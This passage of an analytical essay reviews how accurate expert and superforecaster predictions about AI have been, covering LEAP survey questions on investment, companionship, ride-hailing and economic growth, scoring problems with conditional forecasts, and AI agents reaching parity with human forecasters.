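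The investment forecast is the easiest to misjudge because it uses a series from Our World in Data that counts only certain private deals. The series leaves out investment by publicly traded companies, companies' own research spending, government money and the construction of data centres. Five technology companies spent $412 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, more than one and a half times the forecast for 2030, but the series excludes that spending. If a large AI company goes public, its later investments should also drop out, so the measured figure could fall while total investment rises.

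The companionship question depends on people's own reports of daily use. A survey of how many adults have ever confided in a chatbot would give a higher figure, and a survey of teenagers would describe a different population. The number of driverless trips is easy to find, but the ride-hailing forecast is about their share of all trips, so a scorer also needs the total from Uber, Lyft and the rest.

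The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for any of these social questions. The early evidence about the panel's accuracy comes from its forecasts of AI capabilities. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33 per cent by 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The error is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out under the post, the set had only 15 problems. The forecast for 2026 was therefore about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five.

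In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In less than three weeks, AI had made more than four-fifths of the gain that experts expected over eight months.

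The panel was also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a prize of $1 million each. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 per cent, and another quarter put it above 81 per cent. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so the event has happened about 14 years before the deadline. If the question resolves as true, the Brier score is 0.16 for the median expert and at least 0.49 for the quarter who gave the lowest probabilities.

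For the earliest deadline, the end of 2027, the formal answer could still be no even if every mathematician accepts the proof. The question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable.

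### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used similar methods for their survey on the economic effects of AI. Respondents expected US output to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year overall, and by about 4 per cent a year if AI progress is rapid. After ten years, an economy growing at 4 per cent would be about 16 per cent bigger than if it had grown at 2.5 per cent.

The 2.5 per cent forecast can be scored against the national accounts, but the 4 per cent forecast can be scored only if rapid progress happens. This weakens the incentive to answer carefully, because a respondent who sees a 10 per cent chance of rapid progress should expect that forecast to be scored only one time in ten. Scoring also requires a judgement about which scenario came true, which LEAP leaves to a vote of its panel, the method behind the dispute over its "23 per cent" figure.

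A scorer can check whether one person's conditional and overall forecasts are consistent before the outcome is known. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and expect growth of 4 per cent in that case and 2.5 per cent overall. Their forecast for the other scenarios must then average about 2.1 per cent (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.1 ≈ 2.5). If they say 3 per cent instead, at least one of their answers is wrong. The check works for an individual's expected values but only roughly for a panel's medians, which need not satisfy the same equation.

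As with the job losses estimated from the same survey, the gap between scenarios reflects more than AI's effect. Rapid progress is more likely when capital is cheap and no war interrupts the supply of chips, and both would raise growth anyway. The institute acknowledges this difficulty in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on a later LEAP survey, which says that comparing scenarios helps to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists conditional questions first among the unsolved problems in forecasting. He writes that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far that success extends to other kinds.

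### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, but the evidence so far doesn't support concluding that they are also underestimating its effects on society. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who were too cautious about benchmarks were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture, where success depended on costs and construction. Forecasting AI adoption is more like forecasting those technologies than forecasting benchmark scores. Firms' early forecasts of their own AI use were also too high, whereas AI spending and revenue have tended to exceed forecasts.

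Test scores and social statistics also differ in which baseline is hard to beat. Benchmark scores can jump on the day a company releases a model, so "no change" and "the trend continues" can both fail badly. Social statistics average over whole populations and usually move more slowly, like the tournament questions on which simple rules beat most individuals. Forecasters on LEAP's social questions should therefore be compared with the trend, because predicting the right direction is not enough to show skill. The AI-assisted share of work hours would have to grow at a constant rate of about 28 per cent a year to rise from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 18 per cent in late 2030.

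The evidence that general forecasting skill transfers between subjects is more encouraging. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Across 12 fields, events generally happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. The study measured how well calibrated crowds were over periods from hours to years. It does not show that a person who predicts benchmarks well will also predict employment well, or that a crowd can do so five years ahead.

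### Short-run accuracy and long-run trust

People who had been more accurate on the tournament's short-run questions by mid-2025 were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as people who had been less accurate, and the correlations were all close to zero. The short-run results therefore didn't show whose views on the distant future deserve more weight, which the organisers had hoped to learn.

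The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions and found that good forecasters were spread evenly across the range of views, so a policymaker could not choose between those views by siding with the best forecasters. This does not show that short-run accuracy is unrelated to long-run accuracy, because nobody can measure accuracy about 2100 yet.

The finding may also reflect noisy measurement. Thirty-eight questions are too few to rank people reliably, and random error in a ranking weakens its correlation with anything else. With at most 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a quarter of the variance in measured accuracy were real, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15 and could easily be missed.

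The four AI results favour the domain experts over the superforecasters. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If all four came from one surprise about language models, the ratio is closer to 3. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now lean towards the experts on AI capabilities, but how far depends on how independent the results were, which can't be determined from the scores. The two groups also disagree about the future. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

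The gap between the groups has since narrowed. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and that where they differ, experts usually expect slightly more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave similar answers. Accuracy scores may not help anyone choose between the panel's members until their answers diverge.

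AI systems are now serious competitors to both groups. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the institute judged AI agents to be statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models still couldn't compete. Five months before the July announcement, the institute published a LEAP survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that the survey's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. The July result showed parity, so it does not settle when AI will beat superforecasters.

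The next large set of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030 and includes questions much closer to social effects, such as how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work, and what share of US output will come from software and information services. LEAP's forecasts for work hours, investment and companionship fall due at about the same time. Some forecasters will have had short-run scores for several years by then, so researchers will be able to check whether those who predicted benchmark results well also predicted employment well, which has not yet been possible in any exercise.
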